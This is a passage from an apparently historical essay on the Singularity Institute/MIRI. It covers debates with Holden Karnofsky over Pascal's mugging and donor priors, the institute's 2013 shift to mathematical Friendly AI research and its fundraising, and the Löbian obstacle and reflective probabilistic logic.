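The example works because the donor gave the great prize a chance of only one in 10,000, and Kaas argued that a case against existential risk charities needs an even more extreme prior. In Karnofsky's first model, a value ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10²² times less likely than one at the centre. To find out how sceptical a donor would have to be in practice, Kaas assumed that a charity does either as much good as estimated or none. Anna Salamon had estimated in a talk at the Singularity Summit that research on AI risk would save the lives of eight people alive today per dollar. Kaas compared this with international aid at $1,000 per life saved. Even if future generations counted for nothing, aid would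 be the better choice only if Salamon's estimate had less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

This calculation is less impressive than it looks, because a donor who doubts the estimate could think it is 1,000 times too high, rather than exactly right or worthless. Kaas acknowledged that one could quibble with Salamon's reasoning, but thought the conclusion could hold even if the estimate were reduced by a few orders of magnitude.

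His example of asteroids is stronger, because people understand the danger and the work has been done. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. Removing that risk for a century saves about 10,000 present lives on average. The search for asteroids cost roughly $100 million, or $10,000 a life. That is ten times the cost of saving a life through aid, so the search is the better buy only for someone who also values the future it protects. The estimate doesn't depend on a guess about an unknown technology, so a small chance of preventing a disaster isn't enough to make a project a case of Pascal's mugging.

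Kaas also tried a prior with thicker tails, of the kind Karnofsky had said would lead to the same conclusions. In it, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The probability falls 1,000-fold while the impact rises only 100-fold, so a mugger gains nothing by promising more. But a one-in-a-million charity may not be hard to find. Most of the million are obviously not contenders, and the donor does not have to identify the exact one. If it is among 100 candidates, giving to one of them at random would save on average at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, which already matches international aid at $1,000 a life. Everyday evidence overcomes much longer odds. When someone meets a friend in a foreign city, the odds beforehand against it being that person may have been billions to one, yet a good look is enough to recognise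 them.

Kaas proposed testing a person's scepticism with an imaginary coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds that humanity has such a future. Forty heads in a row multiply the odds by about a trillion, so anyone whom 40 heads would convince started with a prior not much below one in a trillion. By this standard, few people have a prior low enough to cancel out stakes that large.

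But the coin test alone does not show that donating to MIRI is a good idea. Someone can believe that the future is vast and fragile and still doubt that a particular research group can protect it. Karnofsky made a similar point in the comments. He said he had always agreed that the Bayesian adjustment does not defeat the case for existential risk charity. In his view, it defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that it can make an impact. He thought that he and Kaas both wanted a strong overall case for a charity's likely impact, but that they probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made one.

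The mugger's argument was harder to answer. Kaas discussed priors like AIXI's, which give higher probability to whatever a short computer program can describe. A short program can produce a number far too large to write out, so under such a prior the mugger's promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. One remedy is a utility function with a ceiling, such as a commenter's example of 1 − 1/*X*², where *X* is the amount of some good thing. Someone who already has 10 units has a utility of 0.99, and no promise, however large, can add more than 0.01. Kaas listed this remedy among several without choosing one, and noted that Karnofsky had not endorsed anything like it.

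### Was the probability tiny?

SI's leaders answered the charge of Pascal's mugging more simply, by saying that their chance of success was not tiny. In the comments under Kaas's post, Yudkowsky demanded to know who believed in Pascal's mugging. He thought it was bad reasoning to say that a probability could be as small as one liked, because it made the speaker insensitive to the facts.

A reader answered with a video of a talk on AI risk. Yudkowsky watched it and found a calculation with four parts:

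- an 80% chance that someone eventually builds AI
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone
- a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards
- a 30% chance that the current work is the reason they manage

These figures multiply to about 7.7%. Yudkowsky did not necessarily endorse them, but he said that an around 7% chance of a large payoff is a normal reason to act, and that people start internet companies on such odds.

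He is right that this is nothing like the mugger's offer. A single donation changes the odds very little, but that doesn't make it a mugging. If a programme costing $100 million has a 7% chance of success, a gift of $1,000 raises the chance of success by 7 in 10 million on average. Nobody calls a gift to a political campaign or to cancer research a mugging, though it also changes the odds very little.

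The 30% figure is the weak point. As the reader objected, it has to be the chance that humanity survives with SI and would have died without it, and SI had shown little to justify so high a figure. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, because hardly anyone else had been working on the problem. A donor who puts it at 1% gets a total of about 0.26%, or one in 390. That is still much too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, but it gives the donor a strong reason to look for an organisation with a better chance.

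The calculation also leaves out the possibility that Karnofsky considered most important, that the institute's work could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a gift has a 3-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a 4-in-a-billion chance of causing it. The gift does harm on balance, and if the future is worth a million times more, the expected harm is a million times greater. Enormous stakes are a reason to give only if the donor knows that the gift is more likely to help than to hurt. Kaas conceded that a donor would have to check this, and mentioned Karnofsky's argument that the institute failed the test.

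### Which charities should a donor compare?

Muehlhauser wrote his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) mainly for people who already considered existential risk humanity's most important problem. He gave two reasons why they should put AI first. One was that a Friendly AI could use its intelligence to prevent every other existential catastrophe, perhaps for billions of years, whereas making synthetic biology and nanotechnology safe would gain only a few years or decades before the next dangerous technology arrived.

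His other reason was that AI would probably be the first such risk people faced, partly because it was more likely than other dangers to kill everyone. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus in bunkers stocked with food and medicine, but a hostile superintelligence could look for the survivors.

A commenter pointed out a gap in the asymmetry argument. Knowing that solving AI risk "could" solve the other risks tells a donor very little, because the attempt must also have a good enough chance of working to beat the alternatives. If solving AI risk is worth five times as much as solving another risk but is ten times less likely to work, the other risk is the better target. Karnofsky similarly complained that Muehlhauser had discussed how beneficial it would be to deal with AI well, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help.

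The asymmetry also depends on building an AI powerful enough to police the world and safe enough to trust with the job, because only such an AI would remove all the other dangers. Karnofsky's first objection was that launching one would probably end in disaster. If people avoided an AI catastrophe another way, such as by building only AI tools, they would still have to deal with engineered viruses.

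Muehlhauser then compared SI with the only other organisation working as directly on AI risk, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He thought Oxford's academic credibility complemented SI's freedom to do unusual things that attracted people to the cause. Yudkowsky was content to let someone else make comparisons with other charities, such as one for "Rare Diseases in Cute Puppies".

Karnofsky thought SI should be compared with every organisation that asks for donations. He rejected Nick Bostrom's claim, which Muehlhauser had quoted, that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. Without that premise, SI had to compete with charities that distribute mosquito nets, and being one of only two groups in its field was no great advantage.

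This disagreement is closely related to the one about the Bayesian adjustment, because a prior has to be based on some group of cases. GiveWell had asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and admitted that nobody had the figures. Karnofsky gave weight to all giving opportunities, and in his experience many had promised enormous value but few had delivered it. Kaas replied that most charities never produce a plausible calculation showing that they are extremely effective, so an organisation that does already differs from them. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them can't be settled mathematically.

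The comparison becomes harder still if ordinary charities also affect the distant future. Karnofsky suspected that people who relied on tiny probabilities overlooked the "flow-through effects" of helping someone. That person may go on to help others, with a small chance of an enormous eventual benefit. Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect. If a poor country of 100 million people brings space settlement forward by a month, he reasoned, saving one person there brings it forward by about 25 milliseconds. He considered this trivial beside reducing the risk of extinction. Nick Beckstead replied that saving lives might affect safety as well as speed, in which case work aimed directly at existential risk would not necessarily be many orders of magnitude better.

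The same disagreement came up again on 16 January 2014, in *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). Karnofsky called it "very questionable" that creating a vast future population was like saving that many lives. Even accepting the premise for the sake of argument, he denied that it was a reason to prioritise extinction risks over other global catastrophes. He drew a curve of living standards that stayed flat for most of history and shot up after the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody fully understands what caused the rise, so any disaster on an unprecedented scale might end it permanently.

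Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's expansion is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic, but thought most of the danger from engineered diseases and climate change came from catastrophes that would leave survivors. Yudkowsky agreed about those two, but thought AI was different because it could arrive from outside the normal course of events, for better or worse. A donor who sided with Karnofsky had many more projects to choose from, including research on how to cool the planet if climate change turned out worse than expected.

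### Give now or wait?

For donors determined to reduce existential risk, Karnofsky recommended a donor-advised fund, in which a donor gives money to a public charity that holds it until the donor recommends a grant. He suggested putting "existential risk" in the fund's name, and noted that one person could set it up for several donors. He did not think donors should support a group just because it was the only one working on a cause.

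He thought withholding money in this way would help SI's mission through its effect on incentives, even leaving aside his argument that the institute increased the danger. His earlier post argues that when donors go by the highest estimate, a charity does best by announcing the most ambitious goal it can and disclosing little about its work, and that waiting for evidence gives it a reason to produce some. A named fund also has an advantage over private savings, because the institute can see what it stands to gain.

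Muehlhauser pointed out that US law does not require the charity that manages the fund to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that opening an account with Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity was simple, that he doubted any of them would refuse a grant to a group like SI, and that anyone could easily test this. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

He mainly argued that it made little sense to withhold money from an organisation that was already reforming. Better management costs money, he wrote, and donors do not find it exciting. He accepted that the mission mattered more than the institute. If someone started a group that was better at reducing AI risk and just as flexible, SI should probably close and try to pass on its donors and best people. But he thought it was easier to fix SI than to replace it, because it already had supporters, money and staff, and had learned how to run an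 unusual kind of organisation. He admitted that it had also damaged its reputation somewhat, a problem a new group would not have.

This is a good argument against cutting off all funds, but Karnofsky did not propose that. It is a weaker argument for giving more. Muehlhauser himself said that many of the reforms had cost very little. A donor could also reasonably wait a year to see whether they produced better research. The incentive argument has a weakness too, because the reforms began eight months before Karnofsky advised anyone to withhold money. The institute evidently had not needed that pressure to start.

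Donors who wait may lose interest in giving. A reader of GiveWell's blog, signing as Jonah S., thought that donating later would do much more good in theory, but he found that saving the money made him less interested in charity and guessed that most people would react the same way.

The larger drawback of waiting is that nothing better may turn up. Wei Dai raised this when he asked how likely a better organisation was to appear within five or ten years. How likely it has to be depends on how much better it would be. Suppose a dollar given to SI at once does one unit of good, and a dollar given to it years later does 0.8, because the work starts late. If a better organisation would do three units of good per dollar, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of its appearing is above about 9%. If it would do only 1.5, the chance has to be above about 29%. Donors who shared Karnofsky's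 fear that the institute was increasing the danger did not need this calculation, since for them waiting was better than giving to SI even if no better organisation appeared.

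## What changed in 2013, and did the exchange cause it?

The Singularity Institute (SI) changed course soon after Karnofsky advised donors to wait, but the dates and the institute's own explanations support only a limited claim about his influence. In May 2012 SI still ran a yearly conference and had only just begun to hand over its rationality training. By the following April it had sold the conference, changed its name and decided to put mathematics first. These changes fit Karnofsky's complaints that SI published little and spent most of its time on things other than Friendly AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits his post with prompting the institute to reflect on its research priorities, though the entry quotes nobody who worked there.

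### A plan from before the post

SI published a strategic plan in August 2011, nine months before the critique. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement on LessWrong, particularly credits Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who had arrived as interns that April.

In the plan, the Singularity Institute put Friendly AI research first among its three core strategies. It saw an opportunity to focus on this research by moving rationality training to another organisation. It intended to continue its public work, though. It hoped to take the Singularity Summit outside the United States, and Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI. Workshops and two more full-time researchers would have to wait until fundraising had grown by $500,000.

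One reader of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* asked why SI was not also spinning off the Summit, if the purpose was to concentrate on Friendly AI. So at least one supporter had noticed the gap between SI's goals and its activities well before Karnofsky wrote about it.

When readers asked what progress SI was making on Friendly AI, Muehlhauser replied that three researchers could achieve more by building a platform for 20 others than by just doing research themselves. Asked when SI would switch to doing mainly research, he said that SI was not sure exactly when and that it depended partly on money.

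### SI gives up its training and its conference

SI announced the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation for its training work, on 8 May 2012. Karnofsky's post appeared three days later.

At the end of July, Muehlhauser's *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012) reviewed the plan goal by goal. He thought CFAR was perhaps the most impressive thing SI had done that year, and described its separation from SI as a substantial part of narrowing SI's work mainly to Friendly AI research. He wrote that supporters were anxious to see SI move from building a movement to doing research, and that he had been "fighting for" this since he became executive director in November 2011. But having researchers solve open problems in Friendly AI was a long-term goal, and he had never planned to be doing it by the end of 2012.

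On 11 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász began a week of work on a single mathematical problem at SI's headquarters in Berkeley. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the main purpose was to find out how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable, with only a small chance of a significant result. The four judged that they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers.

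SI was meanwhile negotiating the sale of the Summit to Singularity University, an organisation co-founded by Ray Kurzweil that teaches leaders in business, science and government about fast-changing technologies. Singularity University announced the purchase on 6 December. In its press release (Singularity University, 2012), Muehlhauser said the money would help SI expand its technical research, and that SI was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. SI put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and could not spend that money on its daily operations.

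Two weeks later Muehlhauser told supporters that this was the biggest shift in SI's operations since the first Summit in 2006. His slogan was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." He said that SI had needed to build a community first, and that the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers if SI could afford them. He had defended SI's activities to Karnofsky in July in the same way, saying that community came first and research later.

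### The new name

The sale included the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, so SI needed a new name. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI said it changed its name because two organisations with "Singularity" in their names would confuse people.

The institute needed a new name because of the sale, and it chose this one partly to appeal to the kind of people it now wanted to hire. MIRI had done some market research, in which researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a general name, because an organisation's work can change. MIRI said the new name also suited its move towards technical research.

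Michael Anissimov, who had handled SI's media work, left in January. MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributes his departure to the sale of the Summit and to major changes in how the institute communicated with the public.

### The strategy of 13 April 2013

From January to March, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards "Friendly AI math".

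MIRI said it was cutting outreach because it was not clear that more would do much good, and because others could now do it better. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had increased its own efforts, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was beginning to do the same. Both had the prestige of a famous university, which MIRI could not match.

The decision about research took more explaining, because MIRI had been doing several kinds. Some of its papers explained existing ideas to newcomers. MIRI had found these very useful, because thousands of people read them after coming across its website, and it also sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month. But it doubted that it needed many more when Nick Bostrom was about to publish a book on the subject. Other papers dealt with strategy, meaning how AI is likely to develop and which actions today would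 help most. MIRI still thought good strategy research was valuable. It nevertheless preferred mathematics, for three reasons:

- **Strategy research is hard to buy.** Very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because the experts had not written most of their analysis down clearly.
- **MIRI had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI.** Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side, and MIRI's workshops had made it a hub for such work.
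- **Mathematics attracts academics more easily.** Strategy research is speculative and rests on assumptions that other researchers may reject. A mathematician can quickly understand a precisely stated problem and enjoy working on it without believing that it matters to society.

As evidence for the last point, MIRI said that Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had commented on a draft of its work within hours of its appearing online. Academics had usually been much slower to recognise SI's work. Still, the comment shows only that a mathematician found the draft interesting, which was all MIRI claimed. The point about comparative advantage is weaker. Yudkowsky was ahead in a field that hardly anyone else had entered, so his lead did not show how he would compare with specialists who took up the same problems.

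Friendly AI also raises philosophical questions, such as how to work out what people would want if they knew more. MIRI called these "philosophy problems" because nobody could yet state them precisely. It hoped they would all eventually become mathematical problems, as Claude Shannon had turned the vague idea of information into a measurable quantity. For 2013 it chose problems that were already mathematical, again because such work was easier to buy and easier to interest academics in.

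MIRI planned to start with workshops because it wanted more evidence about how to produce this research efficiently before hiring. A workshop for four to eight people would cost only about $5,000, so MIRI could try several formats and participants.

### What MIRI kept

The change was less complete than the announcement might suggest. Carl Shulman, one of the staff researchers, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy, and Yudkowsky spent most of the first three months of that year on it. Yudkowsky was also late with his list of open problems in Friendly AI, which SI had promised readers for late August 2012. In April 2013 he was drafting his explanation of one of the problems. In October he still needed to describe "a bunch of" them as quickly as possible, and was thinking of posting a first draft on Facebook.

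MIRI did not stop reaching out to the public either. *2013 in Review* distinguishes direct outreach, which tells people about the dangers of AI, from indirect outreach, which interests them in related subjects such as rationality. MIRI cut direct outreach. Its two public events in the Bay Area drew mostly close friends and produced no major press stories, and several of its talks had no effect that it could detect.

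MIRI had better results with indirect outreach. It paid Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote new chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and it gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. Whenever Muehlhauser noticed someone donating or doing useful research for the first time, he asked how they had found the institute, and the novel was the most common answer. MIRI planned to do more indirect outreach in 2014. Karnofsky had complained about Yudkowsky spending time on the novel, but MIRI went against his criticism because of its own evidence.

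### Muehlhauser explains himself to Karnofsky

In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky and two of his advisers to discuss what MIRI was doing. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains the transcript. Near the start, Muehlhauser said that he had changed his mind at the beginning of 2013 about whether to focus on strategy or on technical research. He gave several reasons:

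- Somebody had to start making technical progress, and he thought nobody else would.
- He expected to learn the answers to some strategic questions only by trying to build Friendly AI. One was how much extra effort it would take to make an AGI Friendly once people knew how to build an AGI at all.
- Technical problems attracted very able people more easily than strategy did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy too.
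- Academics took technical research more seriously.
- Other groups, including CFAR and the Oxford institute, had taken over much of MIRI's former work.

In an online comment the same year, Muehlhauser offered Christiano as an example of how technical work can lead people to strategy. Christiano became interested through a puzzle he enjoyed about using cryptography to confine an AI. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and, in Muehlhauser's opinion, became one of the most useful strategists in the field. Muehlhauser also compared MIRI to a start-up, whose founders should think about strategy for a while and then learn the rest by trying to build something. Karnofsky might have approved of that advice, but he wanted people to experiment with working software, while MIRI planned to work on theorems.

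Yudkowsky's reason was simpler. He thought civilisation was not dealing with Friendliness on its own and probably never would, so MIRI should "just go do it". SI had much the same aim when he co-founded it in 2000.

Neither man gave the 2012 critique as a reason. Karnofsky had opened the meeting by saying that he did not really know what they were working on or why, so he evidently did not think they were following his advice.

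### Did the post cause the change?

It helps to ask of each change when somebody first decided on it or proposed it, as well as when it took place.

| Change | Origin | Carried out or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality training moves to CFAR | The plan of August 2011 | 8 May 2012 |
| Research gets a larger share of the money | Muehlhauser argues for it from November 2011 | December 2012 |
| SI sells the Summit and cuts outreach | Singularity University's offer, mid-2012 | December 2012 to April 2013 |
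| The institute changes its name | The terms of the sale | 30 January 2013 |
| Mathematics comes before strategy research | Planning from January to March 2013 | 13 April 2013 |

Karnofsky's post of May 2012 came too late to have started the separation of CFAR or Muehlhauser's campaign for more research. But he had already interviewed SI's staff in February 2011 and argued with Tallinn that May and June, before SI published its plan. These conversations could have influenced the plan, but nobody has said that they did. The early reforms of SI's management also have another explanation, since Muehlhauser mostly took them from textbooks and advisers.

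The exchange is more likely to have influenced the sale of the Summit, because SI entered negotiations in mid-2012, around the time it was answering Karnofsky. SI could have refused the offer, and Karnofsky's recent complaint about its side activities may have made it more willing to accept. But according to MIRI, it would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through, and its decision to reduce outreach depended on the sale. If that is right, the critique alone had not persuaded SI to give up its largest public activity.

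Supporters of the causal claim can also cite Muehlhauser's concessions, but these show only that he and Karnofsky agreed about the fault. Muehlhauser had accepted many of the complaints about SI's competence, and the later emphasis on research fits the complaints about few publications and remote goals. However, SI would have corrected the fault in much the same way if the two men had noticed it independently, and Muehlhauser had begun to work on it before the post.

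MIRI's April 2013 strategy did not mention Karnofsky or GiveWell, but this means little on its own, because an institute has no obligation to credit a critic in a public plan. The October meeting is better evidence, because Muehlhauser was explaining his change of mind to Karnofsky in person, and it would have been natural and polite to say so if the critique had played a large part. He had even less reason to withhold credit in 2015, when he left to take a research job at GiveWell. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), he wrote that he was proud of MIRI's solid foundation and the momentum of its research, and again did not mention the critique. However, this short farewell does not discuss the causes of the change.

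These statements don't settle whether the post made a difference. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky never say that it made none, and Helm or a board member might remember private discussions in which it did. If it mattered, it most likely did so by strengthening Muehlhauser's position inside SI. He wrote in July 2012 that he had been fighting for the move to research, which suggests that some colleagues resisted, and a famous critique would have given him a useful argument. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, the post became the most upvoted article ever on LessWrong, so his colleagues and donors could hardly have missed it. The post may also help explain why a team was working on mathematics in November, earlier than Muehlhauser had planned. But this is a guess, and the low cost of a workshop explains the timing just as well.

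The evidence therefore suggests that Karnofsky's post did not start the reorientation but may have hastened it. Its effect on SI's writing is more certain. The post prompted replies from Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser counted both towards the 2011 plan's goal of making SI's arguments clearer.

### Did donors apply the pressure?

Karnofsky had advised donors to withhold their money, so he could have influenced SI through its income even if its leaders rejected his arguments. SI was short of funds in July 2012, when Muehlhauser wrote that fundraising had been a challenge and that SI would not finish its reforms unless it raised more within three to six months. But he blamed other things, including a donor's failure to pay a $46,000 pledge, the fact that most donors find management reforms dull, and his supporters' wish for more research. He did not say whether Karnofsky had prompted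 that wish.

In the winter appeal that followed, SI asked people to fund the "pivot to research". Several large donors promised to match gifts up to $115,000. SI reached the target and so raised $230,000, although the appeal ran until 20 January instead of ending on 5 January as planned.

Income then rose sharply. In its report on fundraising, MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives these approximate figures for the year from March 2013:

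| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, with matching gifts from employers | $690,000 |
| Gifts in kind | $89,000 |
| Shopping and credit card schemes | $5,000 |

These add up to about $1.66 million. MIRI put the growth from 2012 at about 75%, which implies that 2012 gifts, excluding in-kind gifts, were roughly $900,000. Most of the growth came from McCaleb's cryptocurrency, without which the increase would have been about 16%.

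MIRI warned that such comparisons are difficult. In earlier years some supporters bought Summit tickets when they might otherwise have donated, and some of the 2012 gifts were meant for CFAR, which was still part of SI.

The figures show that any boycott was too small to stop the institute from growing. They also suggest that donors liked the new direction. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave. About 35 people answered, and about half said they were excited about the technical research. But MIRI could not ask those who had stopped giving, so the survey doesn't show how many people Karnofsky had persuaded. The survey also supports the old argument for building a community first, since 21 of the donors had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter novel.

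The critique had the opposite of its intended effect on at least one donor. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor names Karnofsky's post as one of the biggest reasons for trusting MIRI. The donor had found the proposal for tool AI and several other objections "transparently foolish", and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky then rejected them for much the same reasons. The donor thought for four months before giving. MIRI chose to publish this story, so it doesn't show how most readers reacted, but it does show that a critique can win support for its target by prompting a reply.

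### More of the theory he had doubted

Mathematics was an odd choice for an institute that wanted to satisfy Karnofsky. His third objection had been that theory written in advance would probably be irrelevant by the time anyone built an AGI. This objection applied more strongly to mathematical research on Friendly AI than to anything else SI did. By contrast, a larger community of careful thinkers, or a better understanding of how AI might develop, could be useful whatever kind of AI arrived.

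MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics do not answer the objection. Comparative advantage, cost and academic interest help show whether MIRI could do the research well, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would ever need it. Muehlhauser came closer to an answer in his 2013 comment, where he wrote that humanity would be better off with more Friendly AI research available once AGI was clearly near. This is true only if the research applies to the AGI that people build, which was the point in dispute.

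In July 2012, Muehlhauser had argued that a Friendly AI team would know which research was likely to become obsolete. The new focus also weakened this defence, because that question belongs to strategy research, on which MIRI now spent a minority of its research budget.

Karnofsky had wanted donors to have something definite to check, and mathematics provided this better than MIRI's earlier mix of activities had. Outsiders can check a proof and see whether other mathematicians take up the problem. But MIRI was concentrating on the work that Karnofsky thought least likely to matter. If it had set out to follow his critique, it would more probably have investigated tool AI, which does not appear in its plans for 2013.

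By April 2014, MIRI employed three full-time researchers on Friendly AI and hoped to raise $1.7 million. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that he was more confident in the 2013 change of course than before, for largely the same reasons. MIRI planned to finish a few strategy projects, leave most such work to Oxford and others, and invest more in the mathematics.

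## Did the new mathematical research answer the criticism?

MIRI's theorems would answer Karnofsky's third objection only if they applied to the AI that people later built. MIRI's example of a Friendly AI problem ready for mathematicians was the "Löbian obstacle" to self-modifying systems, named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself thousands of times without a small, separate risk of corrupting its goal each time. One approach is to let the AI act only when it has proved that the action is safe. It would write its proofs in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them.

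Suppose such an AI considers building a successor that is more intelligent but uses the same formal system and obeys the same rule. The AI cannot predict the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will have a proof that each action is safe before taking it. To approve the successor, the AI has to be able to infer "this action is safe" from "the system proves that this action is safe" for any action.

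People make this inference easily about a system they trust. Löb showed that a consistent system can make it about itself only for statements that it already proves. His theorem follows from an older one in four steps:

1. Suppose a system T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the assumption that S is false, and call the larger system T+. From the two together, T+ proves that T does not prove S.
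3. If T+ contained a contradiction, the assumption that S is false would have caused it, and T would prove S. So when T+ proves that T does not prove S, it also proves that T+ is consistent.
4. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. T+ must therefore contain a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

Let S be the false statement "cutting off the city's water is safe". If the AI's system could infer truth from provability for every statement, it could do so for S. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove S, so it could not be trusted.

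The AI can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same principle about T1, and so on up to T100. An AI that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, which can approve one that reasons in T98. The hundredth successor reasons in T0 and cannot approve anything. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page for LessWrong readers, uses "tiling" for an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself in a repeating pattern. The pattern breaks down with proofs of this kind because each version has to reason in a weaker system than its maker did.

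MIRI's researchers and their collaborators also found a use for Löb's theorem in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The group studied programs that play this game and can read each other's code, including one that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If the formal system they use proved that both cooperate, each copy would find the proof and cooperate. The system can therefore prove the statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate.

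### A logic that describes itself, but not exactly

The November 2012 workshop approached self-trust through a related problem about truth. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". One standard response is to discuss a language's truth only in a higher language, which leads to another tower of systems. Another is to leave some sentences neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that this sets no limit on how many sentences are left undefined, including ones that matter to a system reasoning about itself.

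Christiano proposed using probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to a sentence φ, and suppose the system's language has a symbol for P, so that it can discuss its own probabilities. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed that P can satisfy a "reflection principle". For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

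If the system assigns rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that its own probability for rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The same holds for any narrower range around 0.7, but the system need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

A self-referring sentence shows why the principle cannot be exact. Let W be the sentence "the probability of W is less than 0.3". If P(W) were 0.2, the system would be certain that P(W) was below 0.3 and therefore certain of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were 0.4, the system would be certain that W was false, so P(W) would be 0. That leaves only 0.3, but a system that knew this value exactly would also be certain that W was false. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains that a tiny uncertainty about P(W) prevents the contradiction. The system assigns a 30% chance to P(W) being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being 0.3 or slightly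 above.

The group proved that such a P exists but did not construct one. For each assignment of probabilities that respects the rules of logic, they considered the set of assignments that describe it correctly in the sense of the reflection principle. By Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly.

According to Yudkowsky, the four spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and reached a promising one a day after the workshop was due to end. When they released a draft, a reader noticed that its main theorem was trivial as stated because one symbol was missing. The proof did establish the stronger result. Outsiders could now find a mistake in MIRI's work within days, which had hardly been possible with its earlier essays on strategy.

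The result did not remove the Löbian obstacle, as Yudkowsky said when he announced it. Nobody could compute P, and nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that a system satisfying the reflection principle must give zero probability to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and also satisfy a similar principle stated inside the system. Such a system can describe each of its probabilities almost perfectly, but it cannot believe in general that it does so. The proof ruled out the method by which the researchers had hoped a system could gradually learn to trust itself more.

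### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky questioned MIRI's leaders about this work on 27 October 2013. He brought Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI (2014) notes that the participants edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript, so it does not always give their exact words.

In the transcript published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky asked whether the work was likely to contribute directly to good outcomes from AI, and whether MIRI was addressing the right people. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He said the project would need to have taken great care over safety from the beginning, so MIRI was focused more on gathering people to do the research themselves than on influencing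 others.

Muehlhauser added that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably some "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would be very different from a design that put safety first. This was a good forecast, but it made MIRI's position harder to defend, because its director expected the first AGI to be a kind that its lead researcher did not think he could make safe.

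Steinhardt had three doubts. He disagreed that AI researchers generally saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He was unsure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He was less convinced than MIRI that developers had to design AI for safety from the start. He thought that more technical work on safety would let developers add it later, while building it in from the start would take less technical work but much more persuasion of AI developers. Amodei said his own question was similar to this last doubt.

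### Where Yudkowsky wanted proof

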